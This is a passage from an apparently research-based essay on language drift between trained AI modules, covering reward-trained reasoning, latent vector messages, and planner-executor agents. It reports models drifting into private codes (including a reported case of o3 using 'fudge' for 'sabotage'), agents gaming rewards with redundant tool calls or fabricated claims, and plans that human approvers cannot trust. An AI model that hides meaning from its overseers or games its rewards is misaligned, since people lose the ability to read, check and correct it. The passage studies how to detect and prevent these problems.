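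In one case the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures, and the listener still picked the right one. The pair may have come to use this caption for a yellow hat, or for the darker picture. A choice among five captions can carry up to $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits, and the listener needs only one bit to choose between the two pictures, so the captions could carry such a code, much as a selector could send a comma for a positive review.

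### A question rewriter with a fixed partner

A pair may develop a private code even if one side never changes. *Analyzing Language Learned by an Active Question Answering Agent* (Buck, Bulian and colleagues, 2018) examines such a case. A rewriter received clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and sent reworded questions to an existing question-answering system, which stayed fixed. The rewriter's reward was the F1 score of the system's answer.

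The rewriter first learned ordinary paraphrasing, and at that stage most of its questions were well formed. For a clue about the count who influenced Gandhi and wrote *War and Peace*, it produced "Who influenced count wrote war?" After training on the reward, it produced "What is name gandhi gandhi influence wrote peace peace?" It now began 99.8% of its questions with "What is name". Their average length rose from 6.3 to 11.9 words, and they repeated words more often.

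These habits make sense as search techniques. The answering system worked mainly by matching the question against short pieces of text, so repeating an informative word gave that word more weight, and adding another form of a word made a match more likely. The rewriter also turned "dense" into "densey", which the answering system could still use because it processed words partly by their letters.

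The rewriter had produced fluent questions from the same *Jeopardy!* clues before the reward training, so the clues don't explain the drift. This holds even though the clues are odd to begin with and the researchers had stripped them of common words. *Ask the Right Questions* (2017), which introduced the system, also found that its rewrites differed a good deal from natural paraphrases.

So when the partner is frozen, training shifts the messages towards whatever the partner responds to, such as keywords. A single rewrite improved accuracy by only about 2 points over the original clue. The full system, which tried many rewrites and chose among the answers, gained 11.4 points.

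### What each brake holds in place

A common safeguard is to penalise the speaker for moving away from the model it started as. If the original model $\pi_0$ gives a word or caption probability $p$ in some context, and the speaker always uses it there, the penalty is proportional to $-\ln p$. Suppose the original model would write "punk" for a child once in a thousand times. Using it every time then adds a penalty of 6.9 units per use. But if "Mike has a hat" was already one caption in five for a certain picture, always choosing it adds only 1.6 units. The penalty therefore works best against broken sentences and very unusual words, and much less well against a code made of ordinary sentences. In the picture game, it nearly eliminated ungrammatical messages, though people still did worse with the fine-tuned speaker than with the original captioner.

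Rewarding an agent for messages that an ordinary language model rates as likely encourages fluent English but does not preserve what the words mean. Lee and colleagues give the example of an agent that means "two elephants and one lion" but sends the fluent sentence "democracy is a political system". In the translation game, this reward produced smoother sentences that sometimes left out details, such as that a man's jacket was black.

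Grounding in images adds a check on meaning. A separate model, trained on photos and captions, scores how well the English message fits the photo, so writing "punk" for "child" lowers the score. Lee and colleagues found no such swaps when they combined this score with the reward for likely English. The image score alone raised the English only from 12.4 to 14.2 BLEU. The method also requires messages about visible things, since a photo can't show whether "urgent" has kept its meaning.

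In the picture game, freezing the captioner and training only a chooser gave the best results with people. The chooser picks from 20 captions the captioner proposes, so it can't invent new words. It can still select the captioner's mistakes and use them as a code, which is probably how "tree" came to mean the ground.

To counter pragmatic drift, Lazaridou and colleagues replaced the learning listener with a fixed one trained on human captions. People's success rate then rose from 69% to 75% for the speaker with the penalty and from 81% to 86% for one of the choosers, but it fell from 71% to 68% for a speaker trained on captions and the reward together. Unlike the *Jeopardy!* system, this listener had learned from informative human captions, so a speaker that adapted to it was mostly adapting to people.

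Another approach, used in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020), is to periodically replace agents that have trained on the task with new students that learn by imitating them. This makes a pair's odd habits less likely to persist. In the same kind of translation game, German improved by 11.3 points and English lost 10.2 when nothing was done to limit drift. With a strong built-in constraint, English still lost 6.0 points. Seeded iterated learning countered the drift while the agents kept improving at the task.

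*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) proposes showing agents the same events, testing whether they apply a term the same way, and letting them reason only with terms that pass. Regular retesting can catch later drift. Disagreement fell by 51% among fine-tuned language models. But the test compares agents only with each other, so two agents that both use "punk" for "child" would pass.

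### Language models trained on correct answers

The networks in these games were tiny, and a modern language model knows far more about how people use words. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, tested whether such models drift when the reward depends only on the final answer. They studied the reasoning a model writes before it answers, so the text stays within one model. (Reading such text to supervise a model raises problems of its own.) The reward treats this text as it would a message between modules. If $z$ is the reasoning, $x$ the question and $y$ the correct answer, the expected reward is

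$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_z \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(y \mid x, z).$$

Training does not penalize changes to the reasoning that leave this sum unchanged. Sullivan and Koller prove that drift can therefore grow without limit, whereas training a model to imitate example texts bounds it.

They also prove that any fixed limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, and conclude that readable reasoning can't be kept without a loss of performance. The proof doesn't quite support this. Their measure of drift is

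$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(z, y \mid x)\,\big\|\,\pi(z, y \mid x)\big)\Big],$$

which compares the model with the human distribution $P$ over reasoning and answers together. Suppose a model's reasoning is exactly like that of people, who go on to answer correctly 90% of the time. If the model answers correctly 99% of the time, its drift is 0.14. At 99.9999% it is 1.06, and it goes to infinity as the errors disappear, although not a word of the reasoning has changed. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in this theorem can come entirely from the answers. They reply that, on problems people usually get wrong, ordinary human reasoning followed by a correct answer would no longer mean what it says. That is plausible for some problems, but it doesn't follow that clear and correct reasoning must lower the score.

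Their experiments are more informative. They trained three small language models, with 1 to 1.5 billion weights, on school maths problems, using either example solutions or a reward for correct answers, with five runs of each kind. They then gave other small models part of the reasoning, without the question, and had them predict the original model's answer.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after reward training | Readability for other models | Readability for other runs of the same model |
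|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8% | 23% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma | 3% | 12% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen | 61% | 79% | 0.02 | 0.56 |

(The last two columns compare reward training with training on examples, and a negative number means that the reward made the reasoning harder to follow.)

Llama and Gemma had to learn something mostly new, and their reasoning became less readable. Qwen could already solve most of the problems, and about two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after giving an answer. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift occurs when a model has to discover new behaviour. They tested only three models on one set of problems, so their conclusion is a reasonable hypothesis rather than a firm result. The test also depends on where the calculation appears in the text, because reasoning that leaves the decisive step to the end is harder to guess from, even if it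 is clear.

The results in the last column resemble those from swapping speech encoders. Llama models trained on the same problems with the same reward had more trouble following each other than Llama models trained on examples did, so each run seems to have drifted in its own direction.

Larger models have shown similar signs. *Verifiable Semantics* cites a report that OpenAI's o3 consistently used "fudge" to mean "sabotage" in its reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, mixed English and Chinese. According to Sullivan and Koller, its developers found that a penalty for mixing languages made the text more readable but lowered performance. In the 2019 translation game, constraints on drift had improved both readability and performance. The difference may be that ordinary English could already express what the translation task required, so drifting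 from it helped the networks little.

### Readable messages can still fail

Meaning can also change between agents without any joint training. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) passed technical product reports through three language-model agents, which interpreted them, wrote advertisements and polished the copy. Small edits that each looked reasonable added up to misleading claims. A penalty during training wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because the shift came from repeated rewording.

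A message can even be accurate and clear and still leave out what the receiver needs. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, give the example of one agent that knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another that knows which one arrived. If the two types are equally likely, each agent can correctly report a 50% chance of a match, and the reports together reveal nothing. Sending the names of the connectors would settle the question. They define the loss as

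$$\Delta_P = I(Y; U \mid S, P),$$

the information about the answer $Y$ in the agents' private evidence $U$ that is missing from their probability reports $P$ and the shared information $S$. Here it is one bit, the whole answer. In a larger version with orders and products, combining the reports gave 44 correct answers out of 60, and passing on the underlying facts gave 60.

A model sometimes made mistakes even when the message was complete. Given a full table of 1,024 entries in a compact code, it looked up the right entry in only 22 of 25 cases. It got all 25 right when the researchers let it reason for longer.

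Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, think such problems call for a different medium. A model's internal state is a long list of numbers, and many different states can produce the same sentence, so a receiver can't recover the sender's state from the words. They argue that these errors build up as agents keep talking. But a receiver seldom needs the whole state. In Chu and Shen's example, two words were enough, and the exchange failed because the sender chose the wrong ones.

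### How Interlat sends a vector

Researchers have begun to build systems whose agents exchange latent messages, which are vectors passed between models in place of text. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, Interlat. The paper cites estimates of about 15 bits for a word piece and 40,000 for one internal vector. The second figure is the vector's capacity in principle, and a task may need very little of it.

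In the basic version, a sender writes a plan for carrying out a task. For each word piece $\ell$ of the plan, the system saves $h_\ell$, the vector in the sender's last layer just before the sender chooses that piece. The message is the sequence of these vectors, $H = [h_1, \dots, h_L]$. A small adapter network rescales them, and the system inserts them into the receiver's input between two markers, where word vectors would normally go.

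The receiver has never seen such input, so it has to learn to use it. Its training loss is

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda_S L_{\text{sep}} + \lambda_A L_{\text{align}}.$$

The task loss penalises wrong actions. The separation loss rewards the receiver for responding differently to the right message and to one from another task, so that it can't ignore the message. The alignment loss keeps the receiver's predictions close to those it would make from the written plan, because otherwise it could satisfy the separation loss by producing strange words. The researchers also replace a random share of the message, starting from the beginning, with the ordinary vectors for the plan's words. Without this gradual transition, success on familiar tasks fell from 70% to 33%, and without the adapter it fell to 4%.

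Only the receiver learns at this stage, so the sender's vectors can't drift. To shorten the messages, Du and colleagues then freeze the receiver and the adapter and train a new sender. This sender feeds each vector back into itself to produce the next one, without writing a plan, and stops after a fixed number, such as 8 instead of several hundred. Its losses fall when the receiver acts correctly, when the receiver's predictions are similar to those from the full message, and when the vectors point in a similar direction to the full message's on average.

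The researchers tested this on simulated household tasks. With Qwen2.5-7B as the receiver, the results included:

| What the receiver gets | Success on seen tasks | Success on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full vector message | 70.5% | 65.4% |
| Plan in text | 64.3% | 62.4% |
| No message | 62.1% | 62.2% |
| Vector message from another task | 61.4% | 61.9% |
| Random vectors with similar statistics | 65.7% | 64.9% |
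| 8 vectors from the trained sender | 66.4% | 60.5% |

Cutting the message to 8 vectors reduced the time needed to produce it from 9.19 to 0.39 seconds, the basis for the claim of up to 24 times lower latency. The short message kept about half of the full message's benefit on seen tasks, but on unseen tasks the receiver did no better with it than with no message.

The vectors' advantage over text is also smaller when the comparison is with a single agent trained on complete written plans, which reached 67.1% and 64.9%, close to the scores with the full vector message. On a set of maths problems, written reasoning did better overall, at 38.4% against 36.9%, although the vectors did slightly better on the hardest ones.

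### Looking inside latent messages

Intervening to swap in a message from another task removed the whole benefit, which suggests that the receiver uses something specific to the task. But random vectors with about the same mean and spread as real messages, and none of their finer structure, worked almost as well on unseen tasks. That result may be peculiar to this model, because random vectors did much worse than real messages with the two other receivers that Du and colleagues tested. A swap can also hurt performance because the separation loss trained the receiver to react to mismatched messages, rather than because the receiver uses the content of the right one.

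*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) proposes a more systematic audit, which replaces messages at the point where one model's vectors enter another. It adapts measures from earlier work on invented languages to test whether the message depends on what the sender knows and whether the receiver's behaviour depends on the message. Communication requires both, but neither shows what the message means.

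Du and colleagues made only a limited attempt to interpret the messages. They projected them onto two dimensions, where messages from the same kind of task formed clusters. They also converted vectors from the trained sender into probabilities for the next word, which were spread over more words than before training. They take this as a sign that the message keeps several possible plans open, but it could equally mean that the vectors no longer correspond well to any particular word. They didn't translate messages into sentences and test whether the translations were right.

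Natural language autoencoders, described in *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026), might do this. One network turns an internal vector into a verbal description, and another rebuilds the vector from the description. The closer the rebuilt vector is to the original, the more information the description has preserved. But if the two networks are trained together, the description is also an intermediate output, and they can rebuild the vector accurately even if they use "punk" to mean something else. A stronger check would be to change one word of the description, rebuild the vector, send it to the receiver, and see whether the receiver's behaviour changes as the new word implies.

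*Beyond tokens* (2026), an overview of latent communication, reports that the field has settled on a compromise, using text where people need to oversee the result and vectors for signals between agents. The final answer and its justification stay readable, but if the answer is wrong, an engineer can't tell from the messages which agent made the mistake. Du and colleagues also built chains of three agents, in which a "strategist" sends vectors to a "compiler", which sends vectors to the agent that acts. All three can learn together from the final result, so the first two could divide the work very differently from what their names suggest, as the modules for finding and filtering dogs did.

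### Foreign codes or stable formats

People disagree about whether anyone could decipher such messages. Pierucci and colleagues argue that a model may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They add that these distinctions could spread and stabilise among interacting agents, while any text the agents exchange shows only part of them. Their formal argument is that finite descriptions are countable but the possible properties of a space of internal states are uncountable, so some properties must lack a description.

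This proves less than it seems to, because the same is true of the length of a stick, which people can measure well enough for any practical purpose. Whether trained models use such properties is an empirical question, as Pierucci and colleagues say. A better reason for concern is that modules trained together can settle on many different codes, and a code unlike human concepts may work better if those concepts divide the task inconveniently.

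The online forum essay *Internal Interfaces Are a High-Priority Interpretability Target* is more hopeful. It is about parts within one network, but its reasoning also applies to separate modules. If a customer orders sculptures from an artist by number, "1" has to refer to the same sculpture every time. If there are too many sculptures to number, the orders will probably describe features, such as how many people to show and with what expressions, and each term still has to keep its meaning. Modules that work together likewise need a consistent format. Anyone who deciphers that format can read every message in it, and can change a message with fewer side effects than changing the network's weights would have.

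A reader of the essay objected that useful systems needn't have clean boundaries. He had spent five years reading the source code of a widely used database, where one central function is more than 1,500 lines long and refers to hundreds of variables. Twenty years of optimisation had produced shortcuts between parts wherever they were useful. Another reader replied that even this function has comments dividing it into five phases, and that most of its conditions involve only a few variables. Part of this dispute doesn't arise for systems of separate agents, because their designers decide where one module ends and the next begins, although bypasses can still blur the boundary.

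The two positions are compatible, since a format can be stable and still use distinctions unfamiliar to people. There is also some evidence for a limited kind of stability. When Du and colleagues trained a Llama model to receive vectors from a Qwen model, it succeeded on 71% of tasks, so one model family can learn to use another's vectors. However, the Llama model needed training to do this, and its success doesn't show that a person could read the vectors. The failed exchange of speech encoders points to another limit, since a dictionary for one encoder's vectors would have been useless for the other's.

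An interface that many modules share should be easier to decipher. If one sender serves ten receivers, changing what a vector means helps only if all ten adapt at once. Another reader of the essay pointed out that training a module added later to use the existing format would also be easier than getting the others to adopt a new one. Designers therefore have reason to make several separately trained modules use the same messages, and to freeze the format before anyone spends months deciphering it.

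## Planners and tool callers trained on the final result

A plan is a message that another module has to carry out. In the translation and picture games, training on the final result changed what words meant to the agents that used them. Developers now use the same kind of reward for agents that plan, call tools and write answers, so the wording of a plan may become a poor guide to what the system will do.

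### From a question to an answer

*In-the-Flow Agentic System Optimization for Effective Planning and Tool Use* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind called AgentFlow. Its planner reads the user's question and a shared record of the work so far, sets the next sub-goal and chooses a tool, such as a web search or a module that writes and runs Python code. A tool caller, which many papers call the executor, then uses the tool. A verifier decides whether the result is valid and whether the record contains enough to answer the question. If it doesn't, the planner takes another turn; otherwise, a writer composes the answer from the record.

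Suppose a user asks how many people live in the capital of Australia. A good plan is to find out which city is the capital and then look up its population. The tool caller searches for Canberra, and the writer reports the number.

In the main experiments, all four AgentFlow modules started as copies of one language model with about 7 billion weights. Training changed only the planner, so it could adapt to the other three modules while they stayed fixed. AgentFlow's average accuracy was higher than that of the best competing systems by 14.9% on search tasks, 14.5% on maths and 4.1% on science. These figures compare whole systems, so they don't isolate the effect of training the planner.

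### One model in several roles

A single set of weights can also do several jobs. *Multi-Agent Tool-Integrated Policy Optimization* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes MATPO, in which one language model acts as planner or worker depending on its prompt. The planner writes a subtask, a fresh run of the same model works on it as the worker, and only the worker's final reply goes back to the planner. This keeps long, messy web pages out of the planner's input. On three benchmarks, MATPO scored 18.38% higher in relative terms than single-agent systems.

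The training signal covers both roles. If $\tau$ is the whole run and $r$ its score, the update follows $r\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\tau)$, where

$$\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\tau) = \sum_{\text{planner's steps}} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a) \; + \sum_{\text{workers' steps}} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a).$$

The search results don't appear in the sum, because the search engine has no weights to train. Every step by the planner and the workers is multiplied by the same $r$. If the planner and workers were separate models, each would be trained on only its own part of the sum, but the score would still be the same for all. Mo and colleagues prefer one model mainly because a planner and $K$ separate workers would require running $K+1$ models during training.

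Sharing weights may also affect how easily a private code develops. With separate weights, one model has to learn to write the code and another has to learn to read it. In a shared model, a single update can change both how the code is written and how it is read. But the shared model also writes the final answer, which has to stay in ordinary language, and that may discourage odd usage in its other outputs. It isn't obvious which effect is stronger.

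Some designers drop the modules. *Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift from pipelines towards "model-native" agents, in which one trained model learns to plan, use tools and manage its memory. Such an agent has no separate planner whose output goes to another module, so an engineer has fewer places to look for a fault.

### The same score for every step

During AgentFlow's training, a language model compares the final answer with the known correct one and gives a score of 1 or 0. Every decision the planner made in that run receives this score. Li and colleagues chose this outcome reward because they consider scores for single steps unreliable.

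The system attempts each question several times, and training compares the attempts with one another. The advantage of run $i$, with score $R_i$, is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}.$$

Training makes the choices in a run more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If four runs score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are $+1$, $+1$, $-1$ and $-1$. For the question about Australia, the runs might be:

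| Plan | What the tool caller does | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the capital, then its population | Follows the plan | 1 | +1 |
| Look up the population of Sydney | Searches for Canberra instead | 1 | +1 |
| Find the capital, then its population | Copies the wrong number | 0 | −1 |
| Look up the population of Sydney | Follows the plan | 0 | −1 |

In one run, the tool caller produced the right result despite the Sydney plan, and training reinforces that plan as strongly as it reinforces the good one. Training also penalizes the good plan for a copying error. Each plan's advantages sum to zero over the four runs, so training on this group doesn't push the planner toward either plan.

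Over many runs the good plan will usually succeed more often, but how much more often depends on the tool caller. Suppose half the runs use each plan, and the tool caller normally follows its plan, so the good plan succeeds 90% of the time and the poor one 10%. Their average advantages are $+0.8$ and $-0.8$. If the tool caller gets better at correcting poor plans and the poor plan succeeds 80% of the time, the averages shrink to $+0.14$ and $-0.14$. A more capable tool caller therefore weakens the signal that would improve the plans. If it made every run succeed, all the scores would be 1 and all the advantages 0, so the planner would learn nothing from them.

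When the tool caller is also being trained, it learns from the same four runs to ignore the plan about Sydney, because it was rewarded for ignoring that plan and penalised for following it. That is sensible here, but if most early plans are poor, the tool caller may learn to ignore plans in general. The planner will then have little influence on the final result, so training on that result will do little to improve it.

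Long runs make the problem worse. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveys training methods and represents each run as a graph of events, such as starting an agent, sending a message, calling a tool or combining results. Kimi's Agent Swarm, a commercial system in the survey, uses up to 100 agents and 1,500 steps. One message pointing out a fatal flaw could turn such a run from failure to success, but a shared score gives that message the same credit as routine messages and also rewards agents that contribute almost nothing.

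### Four things a plan can become

The expected reward shows how little the score says about a plan's wording. If $x$ is the question, $z$ the plan and $a$ the tool calls, and if $\pi$ describes the planner and $\rho$ the tool caller, the expected reward is

$$\sum_z \pi(z \mid x) \sum_a \rho(a \mid x, z)\, R(x, a).$$

The plan matters only through its effect on the tool calls, and no term compares its words with them. After training, the plan could be any of the following:

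- An instruction. The tool caller does what the words ordinarily mean, so it searches for Sydney if the plan names Sydney.
- A hint. The tool caller weighs the plan against the question and the search results, and sometimes overrules it.
- A private cue. The plan changes what the tool caller does, but not in the way its words suggest. "Check carefully" might come to mean "use Wikipedia".
- Text that nobody acts on. The tool caller works from the question alone, so $\rho(a \mid x, z) = \rho(a \mid x)$, and the reward doesn't depend on the plan at all.

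If the planner and tool caller are both trained, they can swap the meanings of two phrases without changing the reward, just as the braking system could recode its distances. If the tool caller is frozen, the planner can still learn odd wording that happens to work on it, as the *Jeopardy!* question rewriter did with repeated keywords.

A plan may look sensible even if no later stage acts on it. Training does not push the planner to make the plan worse, and AgentFlow's penalty for diverging from the original model helps keep it fluent. A reader would see a reasonable plan followed by the right actions, much as a passenger can see a correctly drawn pedestrian on a screen that the car's planner never uses.

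Designers often want the plan to be a hint, because a tool caller that obeyed every bad plan would make more mistakes. But when a user has to approve each plan before the system acts, approval gives the user real control only if the plan is an instruction. If the plan is a hint, the tool caller may do something the user never saw, and if it is a private cue, the user has approved the wrong thing.

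Whether a plan is good also depends on the module that receives it. *NEWTON* (2026), which applies AgentFlow's training method to video generation, reports that training AgentFlow's planner to imitate expert runs lowered average accuracy by 19% compared with leaving it untrained. It argues that such failures occur because the planner never encounters its own mistakes during training and can't recover when a tool fails. The expert's plans may also have suited a different tool caller.

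There is some evidence that this kind of training changes the text that tool-using agents produce. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied how agents changed while learning to play the negotiation game Diplomacy, and found behaviours that included language switching and degenerate output.

### Rewarding complete tool use

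One alternative is a local reward, a score for the planner's own output. *Encouraging Good Processes Without the Need for Good Answers* (Li, Hu and Wang, 2025) uses one in its method, RLTR. The planner makes the tool calls and a separate language model writes the answer, but the planner's reward does not depend on that answer. Another language model reads the sequence of calls and judges several times whether it is complete enough for the question. The reward is the share of favourable judgments minus penalties for repeated or faulty calls. A run in an invalid format gets a reward of $-1$.

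The researchers compared this with end-to-end training, in which one model learned both to call tools and to write the answer, and the reward depended on the answer. They tested two sizes of model:

| Model and training | Complete tool use, normal questions | Complete tool use, hard questions | Answers matching the known one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion weights, end to end | 62.4% | 37.5% | 40.0% |
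| 1.7 billion weights, RLTR | 70.2% | 45.4% | 45.6% |
| 8 billion weights, end to end | 69.6% | 44.4% | 45.2% |
| 8 billion weights, RLTR | 82.7% | 54.5% | 51.6% |

The paper describes the result as an 8% to 12% improvement in planning. But the planning score measures the same completeness that RLTR rewards, so an improvement is unsurprising, even though a larger model did the judging in the final test. The last column is better evidence because it uses 855 separate questions that need tools and have known answers.

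The model that wrote RLTR's answers was not trained for the task. The planner and writer therefore could not develop a shared code, but the planner's output was still useful. This resembles the exchange test for speech encoders.

The researchers also had people mark whether the final answers in 925 runs were correct. A model judging the completeness of the tool calls matched these marks 74.6% of the time, compared with 65.3% for the same model judging the answers directly. Judging whether an agent has looked in enough places is apparently easier than judging whether its answer is right. The completeness judgment was still wrong about a quarter of the time, and it doesn't test whether any reasons the planner gives are true.

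Local rewards also create new ways to score well without doing useful work. Zhang reports that agents rewarded for successful tool calls learn to make many redundant ones, and that agents whose messages are rewarded by a judge write longer messages. RLTR's penalty for repetition guards against the simplest form of this behavior.

### Learning to follow plans before writing them

PilotRL, a method from Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PilotRL*, deals with the danger that a tool caller will learn to ignore early plans. One language model plays both planner and executor, and training has three stages:

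1. The executor learns to follow plans written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3. Each action earns 2 points if it fully complies with the current step, 1 if it partly complies and 0 if it doesn't. The executor also earns points for completing the task efficiently and for using the right format.
2. The planner learns to write plans. DeepSeek-V3 scores them for correctness, for how easily the executor can follow them and for consistent form. The task result and format still count.
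3. The two roles train together, and only the task result and the format count.

Lu and colleagues tested three models on text-based tasks such as household chores, word puzzles and mazes. The average scores were:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Three stages in the order above | 69.6 |
| Planner first, then executor, then both | 68.5 |
| All rewards from the start | 67.3 |
| Separate weights for planner and executor | 65.7 |

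The results slightly favour teaching the executor first. The last row is hard to interpret because the planner and executor in that version each trained alone for two passes through the data and never trained together. The lower score could therefore come from the missing joint stage rather than the separate weights.

The third stage is the most relevant to what plans mean, because it removes the rewards for following a plan and for writing a good one. Lu and colleagues tracked plan compliance and plan quality for a Llama model with 8 billion weights. The executor's compliance stayed stable, with a slight rise. Plan quality dipped when the third stage began and then kept rising. Lu and colleagues suggest that the planner was adjusting to what the executor could do.

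This is encouraging and fits the earlier example with two weights, in which modules that already worked well together drifted very little. But the joint stage was only one pass through the data, and a high compliance score doesn't prove that the executor uses the plan. If the planner learned to predict what the executor would do anyway and wrote that down, compliance would be perfect even though deleting the plan would change nothing. This is possible in PilotRL because the planner rewrites the remaining steps after every action.

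The experiments also used DeepSeek-V3 to write the plans for the first stage, simulate the environments, assign the rewards and score the final tests. If its evaluations of a certain kind of plan were wrong, the error would probably appear in both training and testing.

Kimi's developers also remove their extra rewards as training goes on. According to Zhang, the agent that directs the others in Agent Swarm starts with the reward

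$$r = r_{\text{task}} + \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}},$$

where the second term rewards real gains in speed from parallel work and the third rewards helpers for finishing their jobs. Both weights fall to zero during training, so that the agent can't keep collecting points by starting needless helpers. Removing a local reward prevents such abuse, but it also removes whatever direct pressure the reward put on the intermediate steps.

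### Giving credit to one message

Zhang's survey covers 84 works up to May 2026, including benchmarks and older theory. Of these, 23 attach a reward or credit to individual agents, 10 to roles, 8 to the agent that directs the others, 5 to single turns and only 2 to messages. The collection is curated, so these numbers don't measure how common each approach is in the field.

Only one of the two works on messages, C3, estimates how the run would have gone with a different message. The general idea is to go back to the moment before message $m$, with history $h$, and compare it with alternatives $m'$:

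$$\text{credit}(m) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid h, m] - \mathbb{E}_{m'}\big[R \mid h, m'\big].$$

In the example about Australia, replaying the rescued run with other plans would show that the Sydney plan hadn't helped. The method needs extra runs or a model that predicts their results. It also measures only how useful a message is to its current receiver. If "check carefully" makes the tool caller open Wikipedia, and Wikipedia has the answer, the phrase gets full credit even though it doesn't mean "open Wikipedia" in English.

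The CoSIR method defines the value of a message independently of how the receiver reacts. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a game for it in which two to four agents choose among four options. Each option has five ratings of $-1$, $0$ or $+1$, and the option with the highest total is correct. Each agent sees only some of the ratings, so the agents have to exchange them.

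An ideal observer calculates, from the ratings $K_i$ available to agent $i$, the probability that each option is best. The team's surprisal is

$$\Phi = -\sum_i \log_2 P(\text{correct option} \mid K_i),$$

and a message earns the amount by which it lowers $\Phi$. If a rating raises the probability of the correct option from 1/4 to 1/2 for two listeners, it lowers their surprisal by one bit each and is worth two bits. Repeating a rating that everyone knows is worth nothing. A question earns the reduction that a truthful reply would bring.

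Without further rules, an agent could invent a rating that happened to favour the correct option. CoSIR therefore rewards a statement only if it is true and the speaker had evidence for it, and it penalises fabrication. Agents don't lose information points for sharing a true rating that temporarily makes the correct option look worse, for example when the best option has one poor rating.

These rules tie messages to their ordinary meaning more firmly than a reward from a learning partner would. A fixed set of rules and a frozen language model extract the ratings from each message, so an agent that said "safety" when it meant "price" would get no credit for its listener understanding the code, and would probably lose points for a false statement.

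Chen and colleagues compared CoSIR with training on the team's final result alone, then tested the agents on seven other kinds of collaborative task. The averages over the seven scores were:

| Model | Before training | Final result only | CoSIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50.4 | 52.0 | 54.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.6 | 47.8 | 51.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.7 | 30.2 | 33.7 |

CoSIR was better with all three models, although part of the gain may come from another reward, which it gives agents for choosing and adding up correctly based on the ratings they received. The method also needs a task in which someone can list every relevant fact and calculate its value. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended tasks would need a different way to do this.

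### Replacing, shuffling and deleting plans

The three questions about intermediate outputs also apply to plans. A plan is correct if someone who carried it out literally would reach the goal. One can check this with a human expert, or with a simple executor that does exactly what the plan says and never rescues it. To find out whether the system's own executor acts on the plan, and whether the plan carries anything beyond its ordinary meaning, one has to change it. The four kinds of plan should respond differently:

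| Change | Instruction | Hint | Private cue | Text nobody acts on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the plan | Much worse | Somewhat worse | Worse | No change |
| Swap in a plan for another goal | Pursues the other goal | Sometimes misled | Changes in unexpected ways | No change |
| Reword it, keeping the meaning | Little change | Little change | Often fails | No change |
| Give it to another executor | Works | Helps | Often fails | Can't tell |

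(The last entry is uncertain because a plan that one executor ignores may still be good enough for another to follow.)

Deleting the plan is the crudest of these tests, because an executor trained with plans may do badly without one even if it doesn't use their content. Shuffling plans between questions avoids this problem. If the success rate doesn't fall, the executor wasn't relying on the plans' content.

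A tester can also shuffle the steps within a plan. An executor that follows them literally would try to look up the capital's population before finding out which city is the capital. An executor that works out the right order itself would be unaffected, and so would one that treats the plan as a list of keywords. To tell these two apart, the tester could keep the keywords but reverse the meaning, for example by changing "use the 2021 figure, not the 2016 one" to "use the 2016 figure, not the 2021 one".

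The tester could have a frozen language model paraphrase every plan before the executor sees it, as long as that model took no part in the training. Paraphrases leave out details, so the score will probably drop somewhat even when the plans carry no hidden meaning. The tester should therefore measure the drop before training as well. If paraphrasing lowers the score by 2 points before training and by 12 afterwards, the planner has probably started to rely on exact wording.

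Handing the plan to another executor is easy when the modules have separate weights. When one model plays both roles, a copy saved before training can serve as the other executor. If the new planner works well with the new executor but badly with the older copy, the new planner and executor may share a code. But the older copy may be less skilled, so the tester should also give it plans written by a person. If it handles those well and fails only on the new planner's plans, lack of skill is a less likely explanation.

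Before any training, Lu and colleagues prompted their three models either to write and update a full plan or to think one step at a time. Planning raised the average scores from 41.0 to 48.7, from 41.7 to 47.3 and from 49.4 to 53.0, so the plans, or at least the extra text, helped the untrained models. After training, PilotRL scored between 2.8 and 7.1 points higher than models trained on the task result without plans. This shows that learning with plans is useful, but not how a PilotRL executor would behave if its plan were removed or replaced with one from another question.

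Chen and colleagues measured something closer to consistency between words and actions. Using an existing list of failure types, they compared conversations from before and after CoSIR training. The share in which an agent's reasoning didn't match its action fell from 42.5% to 38.8%, and the share in which an agent ignored its teammates' input fell from 26.3% to 22.8%. The share in which an agent withheld information hardly changed, from 18.5% to 18.7%. These figures cover only CoSIR, so we can't tell from them whether training on the final result alone would have made the mismatches more or less common.

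### Why tool calls keep more of their meaning

Many plans end in a tool call, such as `search("population of Canberra")`. Training can't easily change what the tool's name means, because the code behind it doesn't learn. If the planner began to use `calculator` to mean "search the web", the calculator would still receive the request and return an error.

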